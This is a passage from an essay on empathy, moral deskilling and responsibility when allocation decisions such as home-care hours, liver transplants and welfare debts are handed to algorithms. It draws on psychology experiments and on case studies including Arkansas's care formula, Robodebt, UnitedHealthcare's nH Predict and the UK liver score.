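More importantly, the robot carried out the person's choice, whereas an allocation program makes the choice and a person delivers the result. The home-care director who picks a formula is a little like the participant who commands the robot. The nurse is more like the participant who passes on an order, but her order comes from a machine, and none of these experiments tested that.

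Caspar and colleagues compared their scans with scans from 2020 and found that people who gave the shock themselves, even under orders, responded more strongly in some empathy-related brain regions than people who freely ordered someone else to give it. The comparison is rough because the two groups took part in different studies. If it holds, being close to the act does more for empathy than having the power to decide. The nurse who has to tell the woman about her 24 hours may then keep more of her empathy than the director who set them, and an office that replaced the nurse's visit with a letter would reduce her empathy more than it did by removing her discretion.

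As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a study that measures empathy in surgeons, nurses or caseworkers before and after a program takes over their allocation decisions. The claim that delegation dulls their empathy is plausible but unproven, because it rests on experiments with electric shocks and older observations of bureaucracies.

### Moral skill and polyps

Even if a single delegated decision does little harm, years of delegation might, because moral judgement takes practice. The philosopher Shannon Vallor introduced this idea, which she called moral deskilling, in a 2015 paper. She thinks technology could instead help people develop moral skills, which she called "upskilling".

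Green, in *Artificial Intelligence, Decision-Making, and Moral Deskilling* (2019), compares this with flying. He says airlines could automate a whole flight, but they leave take-off and landing to the pilots because those parts need the most skill. By the same reasoning, a hospital should automate the easy allocation decisions and leave surgeons the hard ones. Danaher proposes nearly the reverse, since he would most like to hand over the tragic choices. He does say that people must keep enough hard decisions for themselves, but a transplant surgeon may face few choices as hard as who gets a liver.

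In *Artificial Intelligence and Resource Allocation in Health Care*, Shaikh (2020) also describes moral decision-making as a skill that clinicians learn through consistent practice. She worries that they will rely too much on machines, partly because people often assume machines are fairer. She offers this as a prediction, and the best-known evidence of deskilling in medicine concerns a different kind of skill.

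Budzyń and colleagues published that evidence in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025. They studied 19 experienced doctors who look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer, at four Polish centres. The centres had begun to use AI that points out possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that the share of examinations without AI in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 percent in the three months before the centres introduced it to 22.4 percent in the three months afterwards.

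The study had no comparison group, so differences in the patients or the season might explain some of the change. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warning against concluding that AI alone caused the change.

A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The figures show how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

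| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors did better with the AI. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than at the start. The trial was small, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. It differed from the Polish study, where doctors used AI for some patients and not for others during the same period. Those doctors may have become less watchful without losing any ability.

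These studies could not have settled the question about moral skill even if they had agreed. Another doctor can check whether a polyp is there, but nobody can check in the same way whether a surgeon has become worse at deciding how much a patient's waiting time should count. A surgeon who stops ranking patients also still meets them, comforts them and argues with their families, so she still has plenty of practice in understanding people.

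The loss may be narrower than the phrase "moral deskilling" suggests. Inmaculada de Melo-Martín (2026), in *When Medical AI Works Well*, argues that successful technologies change what clinicians notice, what they ignore and what they feel responsible for. An assessor who fills in the same form for five years may remain as kind as ever but stop asking about anything the form leaves out. The colonoscopy studies are better evidence for this kind of lapse in attention than for a loss of kindness.

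### Whether relief helps people go on caring

Making these decisions in person can also weaken empathy. The physician who "became like a robot to survive" during the pandemic was struggling with the work, not with delegating it to a machine. If moral distress numbs people, a program that relieves it might leave them more sympathetic. A nurse who no longer has to choose which clients' visits to cut may find it easier to sit with the woman who lost her evening visit, because she isn't defending her own decision.

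I find this at least as plausible as the claim that delegation makes people callous. But a program relieves only the distress of choosing, and it can cause another kind. In 1984 the philosopher Andrew Jameton introduced the term "moral distress" for what nurses feel when they know the right thing to do but their institution makes it almost impossible. A nurse who thinks the woman needs 32 hours but has to deliver the program's 24 is in that position. Whether this is worse than having to choose probably depends on how often she thinks the program is wrong and whether anyone listens when she says so.

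Relief might also reduce empathy if it works by making people feel less responsible. In the 2022 experiments, participants who felt more responsible ordered fewer shocks when free to choose, and so did those with a stronger late brain response to the victim's pain. Responsibility and empathy may go together only because considerate people feel more of both. But Kirchkamp and Strobel found that people who shared a decision felt less responsible but not clearly less guilty, so it may be possible to reduce feelings of responsibility without also reducing guilt. Danaher's argument depends on this being true of tragic choices, and nobody has followed hospital staff for long enough to find out.

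### A sick child on a waiting list

Empathy can do harm as well as good, as Batson and colleagues (1995) showed in *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism*. In two experiments, they asked people to make an allocation decision that affected others' welfare. In one, participants learned about Sheri Summers, a seriously ill child on a waiting list, and could move her into a group that would get help immediately, ahead of other children with stronger claims.

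Participants who had not been led to feel empathy tended to follow a principle of fairness, while those led to feel empathy for one person were significantly more likely to break that principle in the person's favour. In the first experiment, even those who showed favouritism agreed it was less fair.

So they knew what fairness required but sometimes acted on sympathy instead. Reminding officials to be fair may therefore do little good, because they may already know what would be fair and still do something else. A rule they cannot bend for one person prevents them from acting on an impulse they themselves think unjust.

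The same thing could happen with livers if surgeons were free to redirect them. B's surgeon has known her for 14 months and has met her children, but has never met A. The surgeon could be impartial if she felt equally for everyone on the list, but nobody can get to know several hundred patients equally well.

Batson's experiments show that empathy can lead people to allocate unfairly, but it does not always have this effect. Lönnqvist and Walkowitz (2019), in *Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity*, induced empathy in participants and found that it did not make them more generous when real money was at stake. Batson's results are enough to justify a safeguard, but they don't show how often empathy leads to unfair allocation in hospitals.

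Batson studies warmth towards a person in need rather than pain on that person's behalf, which matters for what the safeguard should be. A doctor trained to stay calm and kind, without sharing her patient's anguish, could still favour that patient.

### Faces and totals

Many writers on empathy rely on the claim that people give more to a single identified victim than to victims they know only as numbers. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) tried to correct this inconsistency by teaching people about it. People then gave less to the identified victim but no more to the statistical ones. On this evidence, telling a food agency's staff not to be swayed by one hungry family might make them less generous to that family without helping any other.

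Later researchers have struggled to reproduce the effect. FORRT's entry on *Sympathy and callousness* records one replication, a failed attempt by Maier and colleagues in 2024. Whether the victim was identifiable explained none of the variation in giving, to three decimal places. Another team repeated a well-known experiment published by Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov in 2005. They asked 1,835 Americans how much of an imaginary $5 they would give to save one sick child or a group of eight. Showing names, ages and pictures made no detectable difference, and neither did the number of children.

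A 2016 analysis of 41 results found a weak effect, a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be perfect. When Maier and colleagues reanalysed the underlying studies and allowed for journals being more likely to publish positive results, the estimate fell to 0.002.

Critics of empathy should therefore not treat the identifiable victim effect as established, and neither should anyone who hopes that adding photographs to case files will make officials care more. But seeing a name on a screen is much less than having a relationship, so the failed replications do not show that a surgeon who has known B for 14 months can remain neutral between her and a stranger.

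People can also go wrong when they think about numbers. *Numbing or sensitization?* (Ziano, Xiao and colleagues) revisited experiments from 1997 in which people preferred saving 4,500 lives out of 11,000 to saving 4,500 out of 250,000. Both options save the same number of people, but the first saves 41 percent of those in danger and the second less than 2 percent. The original researchers called this preference "psychophysical numbing".

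An aid official could make this mistake without seeing any faces. Suppose she can restore food parcels to 4,500 households, either in a small district where 11,000 have lost them or in a large one where 250,000 have. Helping the small district would look like solving the problem, while the same parcels would seem to make almost no difference in the large one. If the hungriest 4,500 households live in the large district, she should send the food there. The size of the total would not sway a program that counted each household's need, so arithmetic has an advantage over the official's feelings here, even though empathy for individuals is not what misled her.

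### Bloom and the ethics of care

The psychologist Paul Bloom drew on research of this kind in his 2016 book *Against Empathy*. He compares empathy to a spotlight that lights up one person and leaves everyone else in the dark, and people tend to point it at those who are near them, attractive or like themselves. Empathy is also insensitive to numbers, since nobody feels a thousand times worse about a thousand deaths than about one. Bloom wants people to act instead from what he calls rational compassion, which means caring about others' welfare without feeling their pain, and using reason to decide how to help.

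Bloom cites Batson's experiment with the story of Sheri Summers as evidence, but it also complicates his argument. Batson was studying sympathy and tenderness, so the experiment suggests that compassion can also favor one person. Reasoning makes the compassion Bloom recommends fair by spreading it evenly, and an allocation formula is one way to do that. He could accept a committee that cared about all its patients and used a score to choose among them.

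Care ethics grew out of the psychologist Carol Gilligan's *In a Different Voice* (1982). It begins with the needs of particular people who depend on each other, while other moral theories often begin with general principles. The political theorist Joan Tronto lists attentiveness, noticing that someone has a need, as the first requirement of care. For allocation, this suggests a reply to Bloom. A rule can treat people impartially only in the respects it covers, and somebody has to notice what it leaves out.

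Shaikh gives the example of a commercial algorithm used in American health care that gave great weight to how much patients' care had cost. Black patients received less help than white patients who were no sicker, because less money had been spent on their care. Shaikh argues that developers who had thought empathetically about these patients might have realised that people on lower incomes spend less on care even when they are very ill.

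They might have, but researchers exposed the problem by comparing patients' records. Statistics can reveal what a rule leaves out when the omission affects many people in the same way. They are less useful for someone like the Nebraska man whose assessor recorded that he did not wander, because his combination of disabilities may be too rare for any analysis to pick out. His father noticed because he knows what his son's days are like.

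The father would not be a fair judge of how Nebraska should divide its budget, and nobody would ask him to be impartial about his own son, but his knowledge is still valuable. An office can learn from people like him without letting them decide, just as a court can hear from a victim's mother without putting her on the jury.

Bloom can accept most of this, because he objects mainly to sharing people's pain and less to understanding it. The remaining dispute is whether officials who feel nothing will keep trying to understand. Care ethicists doubt it, and some psychologists add that people who act on a principle with feeling are more likely to stay committed to it. That seems right to me about the assessor who has filled in the form for five years, but it is a guess, and the experiments on donations and shocks do not test it.

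### Noticing for one, correcting for all

If empathy is good for noticing but bad for ranking, an institution can try to use it only for noticing. B lost a year because a clinic mislaid her referral, and her surgeon discovered this by listening to her. A third patient, C, would gain 8 years and has been on the list for 6 months. Another clinic mislaid his referral for 18 months, but his surgeon never asked. The weight on waiting is 0.1, as before.

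| Patient | Score as recorded | Score if only B's delay counts | Score if every delay counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.2 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| B | 8.4 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| C | 8.6 | 8.6 | 10.4 |
| First in line | A | B | C |

If hospital staff feel no empathy, they give the liver to A and never learn that their measure of waiting is faulty. If they act on empathy for B, they correct the fault only for her and give her the liver, much as Batson's participants moved Sheri up the list. If they treat B's story as a reason to search everyone's records for lost referrals, they find that C, whom nobody had felt anything for, should get the liver.

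This suggests a test for requests for exceptions. The official should be able to state the reason for the exception without naming the person, and then look for others to whom it applies. The test will sometimes disappoint the person who raised the problem, as it does B. Hospitals would have to do most of this checking between organ offers, because a donated organ deteriorates while staff search several hundred files. A home-care office has less reason to skip the search, since it can restore one client's hours this week and look for similar cases next week.

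Empathy can also help when a committee sets the rule, before any patient is scored. Members who have heard what 14 months of waiting is like may give it more weight than members who have seen only survival figures. But a committee that met only patients with long waits could easily give waiting too much weight, because it would not hear from the patients who would lose out, who may have joined the list last week or not fallen ill yet. The committee should meet people whom each option would disadvantage, and somebody should speak for those who cannot attend. Articulate patients will still have an advantage, so the committee also needs the survival figures.

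Empathy carries the least risk when someone tells patients the result. Once the liver has gone to C, a surgeon's sympathy for B can't push anyone down the list, so she can let herself understand exactly what the news means to B. B has some claim to that understanding if, as Susienka argues, respecting B as a person requires someone to bear the weight of the decision. A hospital that sends a text message to spare its surgeons this conversation withholds empathy at the one stage where empathy could not make the allocation less fair.

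## What institutions did when automated decisions caused harm

A hospital that sends a text message avoids one difficult conversation, but if the decision was wrong, it may later face relatives, lawyers and perhaps a judge. Court files and official inquiries can show how institutions behave at that point, which experiments cannot, at least for the Arkansas home-care formula, Australia's Robodebt scheme, an American insurer's nH Predict tool, and the UK liver score. The important facts in each case are what the system calculated, who could overrule it, what officials said when challenged, how the harm came to light, and who answered for it.

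Most of these cases became known because they went badly enough to end in a lawsuit or an inquiry, so they cannot show how often automated decisions cause harm.

### Arkansas: 280 questions and 23 groups

Before 2013, nurses in Arkansas asked about 30 questions and then decided how many hours of home care each person should get. The state later lengthened the questionnaire to more than 280 questions but still let nurses decide the hours, according to *ARChoices*, Legal Aid of Arkansas' guide to the programme of that name. Starting in 2016, nurses still asked the questions, but an algorithm sorted each person into one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours that nurses could not change.

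The seven plaintiffs reported an average cut of 43 percent, which would take someone from 56 hours a week to about 32, or from eight hours a day to about four and a half.

People noticed the harm at once because their attendants came less often, but they took longer to learn the cause. The public notice of the new rules allegedly never disclosed the new method, according to a case summary by Midpage (2017). In February 2017 a judge temporarily stopped the state from cutting the seven plaintiffs' hours. The state's Supreme Court upheld that order in November and held that the plaintiffs did not have to go through the department's own appeals first, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). In May 2018 the judge ruled that the notice was inadequate because of the omission and barred the formula altogether.

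The department proposed an emergency rule, and legislators approved it the same week (*DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care*, Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, 2018). The judge had objected to how the department adopted the formula, so the department could have made the same cuts lawfully if it had given proper notice.

The litigation also exposed plain mistakes, including one that nobody could have found by looking at one person's letter. The Verge reported in 2018 that the software had mishandled cerebral palsy, giving hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few.

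Arkansas then adopted another system, in which an algorithm placed people in tiers to determine their eligibility. Three elderly, disabled people had been getting 30 to 33 hours of care a week. Under the new system, the department ended one person's care and cut the others' hours, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Huge win for Medicaid recipients in the federal 8th Circuit Court* (2022).

Their case shows how hard it can be to get compensation. The plaintiffs' lawyers explain in *Medicaid Home-Based Care* that a state is generally immune from claims for benefits it wrongly withheld, and that its officials are usually immune as individuals. The lawyers sued the officials anyway, and a court allowed them to hold those officials personally responsible. The state appealed, lost, and only then settled for almost $500,000. It also agreed to repair its appeals process, explain cuts better and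 track key statistics.

### Robodebt: a year's income divided by 26

Robodebt is relevant here because it recalculated how much help people had been entitled to, and because a public inquiry examined it in unusual detail. It was not an allocation decision in the usual sense, since it took back money people had already received.

Australia's Department of Human Services proposed the Robodebt scheme, and the government started it in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments going back to 2010. It relied on "income averaging", which takes a person's annual income from tax records and spreads it evenly over the year. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that this use of income averaging was neither accurate nor lawful.

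An invented example shows why. Suppose a benefit of $500 a fortnight falls by 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above $200. (The real rules were more complicated.) A student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. Then she loses her job, earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights, and claims $500 for each of them, so she owes the government nothing.

| | What happened while she was claiming | What averaging assumes |
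|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | $0 | $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $500 − $400 = $100 |
| Overpayment over 13 fortnights | $0 | 13 × $400 = $5,200 |

Averaging is reliable only for people who earn about the same every fortnight, and people who need benefits for part of a year are the least likely to. The student could have cleared herself with old payslips, but the scheme left her to find them.

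By the end of 2016 the Robodebt scheme faced heavy public criticism. The government kept it going until November 2019, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator. InQld (2023) reported that by then the scheme had wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, or about $2,000 each. The government had planned to save $4.7 billion, but it saved $406 million and spent $971 million doing so.

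When critics asked about the calculation, ministers and officials said it was nothing new. The Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra* quotes the commission's finding of "a constant misrepresentation" that the scheme had not changed how debts were worked out. *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP* recounts its finding that one minister, Stuart Robert, had publicly cited statistics about the debts' accuracy that he knew could not be right. Shorten, then the minister responsible for government services, belonged to the rival party, but he was quoting the report by page number.

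Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission into Australia's Robodebt scheme, had expected to learn how an unreliable method became government policy. In her preface, reproduced in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she wrote that she also found "dishonesty and collusion" to conceal that the scheme had no legal basis.

The government agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement with the victims in 2020. Four years later, the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct.

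### nH Predict: 16.6 days

Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. Many members need a few weeks in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. UnitedHealthcare, the largest provider of these plans, manages this care through its sister company naviHealth, which uses an algorithm called nH Predict.

The tool compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates, among other things, how long they will stay in the facility, how much function they will regain and what help they will need at home. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes a 2019 case in which the tool estimated a stay of 16.6 days. According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth refused further cover on day 17.

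Officially, people can always overrule the estimate. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but not refuse it. Only about 122 doctors, called medical directors, may refuse it, and the company says they never rely on nH Predict to do so. Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* quotes a spokesperson for Optum, another part of the group, calling the tool "a guide".

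The same memorandum describes a less visible use of nH Predict, which helps coordinators schedule reviews of whether a patient still needs to stay. If it predicts a stay of 16.6 days, they may schedule a review for day 16, and a doctor who has not seen the prediction may then refuse cover on day 17. The doctor makes the decision, but the tool has influenced when the case is reviewed.

The news site STAT reported that managers had also set a goal of keeping stays within 1 percent of the predicted length, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. For a stay of 16.6 days, 1 percent is about four hours. If the target applied to the average across many patients, coordinators would have more room for judgement, but a coordinator who let one patient stay longer would still need others to leave earlier than predicted.

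STAT's reporting brought the tool to public attention in March 2023, and families sued in November. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and his family paid for nearly another year, until he died (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*).

Federal Medicare law overrode most of the families' claims, but the court let them argue that the insurer broke a promise to its members. The insurer's documents had said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about members' care. In a March 2026 order in *The Estate of Gene B. Lokken, et al., v. UnitedHealth Group*, a magistrate judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota told the company to hand over documents about how the tool works and whether its makers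 designed it to replace doctors. She did not require it to produce the source code or the data.

No court has yet decided whether the tool replaced doctors' judgement. Under Elkins's (2026) *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, the families have until 31 December 2026 to ask to sue on behalf of everyone affected, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, more than five years after Lokken's cover ended.

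Even a victory might not compensate people directly for lost care. The families' proposed measures of their loss include how much they overpaid for insurance that promised human decisions (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). In August the company asked to add a new defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that companies have filed with regulators.

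### What the "90 percent error rate" means

The 90 percent error rate that news stories often give for nH Predict comes from the lawsuit, according to Potter. The lawsuit alleges that about 90 percent of appeals against these refusals succeeded but that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. At those rates, 1,000 refusals would lead to two appeals and about two reversals. Nobody knows how many of the other 998 refusals were wrong, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

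Later figures on admission to nursing facilities narrow the range a little. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) reported in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) that 19 insurers refused 12 percent of requests in June 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 18 percent of the refusals and won 95 percent of those appeals. For every 100 refusals, the insurers reversed about 17 and upheld about one, while 82 went unchallenged. The share of refusals that were wrong could therefore be anywhere from 17 to 99 percent.

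At least 17 wrong refusals in every 100 is bad, and it also shows the limits of correcting mistakes one at a time. Two senators wrote in a July letter (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2026) that UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7 percent of the refusals that people appealed, but had initially refused 12.9 percent of requests, slightly more than in 2022.

### The liver score: five years and no more

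The main complaint about the UK liver score is that it favours older patients over younger ones. The score was not designed to save money, and it does not affect the number of donated livers.

According to NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), the score compares survival with and without a transplant over five years only. Suppose a 30-year-old would live 3 years without a transplant and 40 with one, while a 65-year-old would live 1 year without it and 12 with it. Over their lifetimes, the younger patient would gain 37 years and the older one 11. Within five years, the younger patient would gain 2 years and the older one 4, so the older patient comes first.

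Researchers in Edinburgh tested the complaint by combining the records of patients at the Scottish transplant unit with synthetic data and calculating their scores. The older and younger groups had equally severe liver disease by the usual measures. The table gives the median for each group.

| | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 263 days | 861 days |
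| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,599 days | 1,573 days |
| Score | 1,317 | 706 |

Older and younger patients would do almost equally well over five years with a new liver. The older patients score higher because the model predicts that they would die much sooner without one. Some older patients could probably get an offer before they were ill enough to meet the minimum criteria for a transplant, while many younger patients would have to become extremely ill first.

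Part of this may be forecasting error. The researchers warn that limited follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data could make the predictions inaccurate. The rest comes from the decision to stop counting at five years, which better data would not change.

That decision is defensible because the 30-year-old who can survive three years may get another offer later, while the 65-year-old may not. After the scheme began, fewer people died in the short term while waiting, and death rates became more equal across age groups. Whether the score harms young patients therefore depends partly on how much weight to give decades of later life against a death this year.

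Surgeons can decline a liver but usually cannot redirect it to another patient. NHS Blood and Transplant can change that rule, and in the first months of the pandemic it let centres consider any of their patients for a liver offered to a specific patient. It ended this arrangement on 9 July 2020 and updated the estimates behind the score on 4 October 2022, according to one of its monitoring reports. The update used newer data but kept the five-year limit, and the policy in force since October 2025 still ranks most patients by benefit.

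A core group reviews the policy and reports to the Liver Advisory Group, so a young patient who objects to the five-year limit can find out which committee to address, though she may not get the limit changed. NHSBT has also discussed the principles with patient groups at annual meetings.

### When people skipped the computer's list

Critics of these systems might want people to be freer to ignore them, as staff sometimes do in American organ donation. A computer ranks the patients who could receive each donated organ, and the regional organisation that collected the organ is supposed to make offers in that order. Staff sometimes skip down the list when an organ is deteriorating and several hospitals have turned it down.

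In February 2025 The New York Times reported that these exceptions had become common. Officials had skipped patients in nearly a fifth of transplants from deceased donors the year before, several times the share a few years earlier. Over five years, more than 1,200 people had died after being passed over near the top of a list, though some might have died anyway or been too ill for that organ. The newspaper found that some organisations had steered organs to favoured hospitals, and that the practice had not reduced waste. That year the federal agency that oversees the system directed the national transplant network to bring the practice under control.

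The people who skipped the list were closer to hospitals and patients than any committee, and some of them were no doubt trying to save an organ. But each skipped patient had a legitimate claim to be offered the organ first. The ranking was useful even when people didn't follow it, because the computer had recorded who should have come next and reporters could count the patients who were passed over. If coordinators had just telephoned the hospitals they thought best, reporters would have had no list to check their choices against.

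### Whether officials blamed the computer

The argument that programmed decisions let institutions disown suffering suggests that officials will say the computer decided. In these cases, they rarely did.

| Case | What officials or the company said | What this left out |
|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | An objective tool had to set the hours | People had chosen the tool and its groups |
| Robodebt | Nothing about the calculation had changed | Averaging alone could now create a debt |
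| nH Predict | Only doctors refuse care | The tool helps set the date of the review |
| UK liver score | Livers go where they bring the most benefit | Benefit stops counting after five years |

Only the Arkansas response resembles the critics' prediction, and it came from a federal official explaining to the state why it could not go back to relying on nurses' judgement. UnitedHealth said almost the opposite. It had promised its members that humans would make the decisions, so admitting that a computer made them would have helped the people suing it. Robodebt's defenders presented a new automated practice as an old one.

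Institutions seem to choose whichever account makes a decision look most legitimate. They point to the tool when the law or the public wants consistency, and to the doctor when people expect a doctor's judgement. An official who says "a person decided" may therefore be avoiding responsibility as much as one who says "the computer decided". If the families' allegations are true, UnitedHealth's managers set a target that did much to determine the refusals its medical directors signed.

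Robodebt also casts doubt on one step of the critics' argument, that officials will stop regarding the result as theirs. People who collude to hide a scheme's legal defects know that the defects are their problem. Agency laundering, in which people who know their part in a decision hide it from others, describes this behaviour better than a fading sense of responsibility does. Junior staff who processed the debts may have felt differently from the officials who concealed the legal problem.

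### Whether written rules made the harm easier to correct

Arkansas has to notify the public when it introduces a rule, and lawyers were able to stop the formula because the department had not done so properly. They could not have used that argument against the habits of individual nurses.

Robodebt used the same flawed method to calculate hundreds of thousands of debts, and anyone could demonstrate the flaw by hand. That made it possible to repay people as a group. The UK score is transparent enough for outside researchers to calculate it for their own patients, but the families suing UnitedHealth have spent years in court and still won't see the code.

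But agencies do not always correct errors that can be proved. Robodebt continued for about three years after public criticism became intense, because the people who could have stopped it did not want to. The Arkansas department responded to a court defeat by issuing a new version of the rule within days. In both places, lawyers and judges had to force changes that the agency could have made itself.

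A written rule therefore helps most when outsiders can read it and someone with power over the agency will listen to them. Outsiders can read the liver score, but its critics mainly dispute a choice about values, which they cannot prove wrong as the Australians could with averaging. nH Predict has so far not fully met either condition, and the promise about doctors has helped the families more than anything they know about the algorithm.

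### Separating automation from cost-cutting

An insurer that wants to spend less can refuse more care with or without a computer. The American insurers' refusals rose in several settings, and nH Predict was not used in all of them, so their records give some idea of how much the technology contributed to the rise.

| Requests for admission | Role of nH Predict | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare, nursing facilities, 2019 | naviHealth began managing some care in July | 1.4% |
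| UnitedHealthcare, nursing facilities, 2022 | naviHealth managed the requests, and coordinators could use the tool | 12.6% |
| UnitedHealthcare, nursing facilities, June 2024 | coordinators had stopped using it for admissions in May 2023, the company says | 12.9% |
| UnitedHealthcare, rehabilitation hospitals, June 2024 | naviHealth does not use it for these hospitals | 66% |

The first two rows are weaker evidence against the tool than they look, because the refusal rate did not fall after coordinators reportedly stopped using the tool for admissions. The rate was also far higher for rehabilitation hospitals, where naviHealth does not use the tool. Sixteen smaller insurers refused 41 percent of requests for those hospitals on average, so UnitedHealthcare was unusually strict there for some reason other than the tool.

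These figures make it unlikely that nH Predict alone explains the refusals, but they do not rule out that it contributed. Staff who had worked with its predictions for years may have kept habits they formed then, and the insurer could have been using other software. The figures also cover admissions, while the lawsuit is mainly about ending stays already under way.

Another insurer, Humana, raised its refusals at long-term hospitals by 54 percent between 2020 and 2022 after holding training sessions for its reviewers. Trainers stressed how expensive these hospitals were and suggested ways to explain a refusal. Senate staff could not establish how far Humana used predictive software to refuse care, but insurers can apparently also increase refusals by training human reviewers to be stricter.

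The clearest sign that automation can matter by itself comes from a different UnitedHealthcare model, which sorted requests into those to approve automatically and those to send to staff. In early tests, clinicians who used it worked faster and refused more requests. The company said the model helped them find previously missed evidence against a request. If so, some of the extra refusals may have been correct.

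CVS, the third large insurer, tested a model it had built to "Maximize Approvals". The model approved too many requests that the company thought it should refuse, and CVS decided that this threatened its profits. CVS later shelved a plan to require fewer approvals in advance because the company would have lost too much in savings. The software could have made care easier to get, but its managers chose not to use it that way.

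The Senate staff called the insurers' data troubling "regardless of whether" software or people had made the decisions. The same could be said of Robodebt. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) quotes the commission's contrast between a view of welfare as support that many citizens will need at some time and a harsher view of the people who claim it. The harsher view was older than the scheme. A clerk with a calculator could have averaged the student's income and sent her the same bill. But sending such bills to 381,000 people would have required many clerks, and some of them would probably have asked to see payslips.

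## Whether human review keeps responsibility real

A clerk who asks to see payslips can stop a wrongful debt only if she understands how the office calculated it, is allowed to disagree, and has the power to cancel it. Those who favor automated decision support assume that the person making the final decision can do all this and therefore remains responsible. If she can't, she is only approving a decision that others have already made.

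### Why people miss a machine's mistakes

Reviewers often accept a machine's output without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias. Much of the research on it has involved pilots in highly automated cockpits. Automation bias can lead people to act on bad advice, as when a nurse approves a cut to 24 hours of care although the file says the woman cannot turn over in bed. It can also lead them to miss problems the machine does not flag. The nurse might never look at a client whose health has collapsed if the program did not list him for review.

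*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) summarises research showing that time pressure and complex tasks make people rely on machines too much, while having to answer to others for their decisions makes them more careful. It also describes the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen a program make mistakes ignore it even when it is more accurate than they are.

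Training helps only up to a point. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites studies in which automation bias persisted after people were trained and explicitly told to check the machine. Explaining a recommendation sometimes made people trust it more even when it was wrong. In other experiments, judges and law students who saw a defendant's risk score gave risk more weight relative to other considerations. A surgeon who sees a benefit score might likewise give waiting time less weight while believing that she had weighed everything herself.

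### Who takes the blame

When a reviewer misses an automated system's mistake, other people may blame her for all of it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that blaming the reviewer harms her and protects the system.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the reactor's water level, so the operators relied on a reading from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but engineers had designed a control room that didn't show them what they needed to know, and managers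 had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

A nurse who approves a cut in care could end up in the same position. If the form has no question about whether the woman can turn over in bed, the nurse may follow every instruction and still not find out, and the office can truthfully say that a nurse reviewed the case.

### A choice of one

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how the number of actions a reviewer can choose from affects how responsible she feels. In the study, 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone in ten short videos. In each video the drone got into difficulty, for instance because of bad weather, and the screen showed six possible actions. Depending on their group, participants could select all six, or only four, two or one because an AI had greyed out the rest as unsafe. They had seven seconds to choose an action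 or reject them all. In the last video every action led to a crash, and participants then rated how responsible they were for it.

People with only one selectable action felt less responsible than people with two, four or six, and the groups that had a choice did not clearly differ. The one-action group also chose most accurately in the first nine videos, while the other groups were about as accurate as each other. The one-action group's advantage was largely due to the study's design, because the AI always left the right action available and this group only had to select it.

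The experiment still illustrates a dilemma. If a system is very reliable, a hospital can prevent most mistakes by leaving the reviewer nothing to decide, but then she is hardly responsible for the result. To make her responsible, the hospital has to let her go against the system's advice, and sometimes she will be wrong to. The dilemma is less severe when the system makes mistakes she can catch, but Faas and colleagues' AI made no such mistakes in those nine videos.

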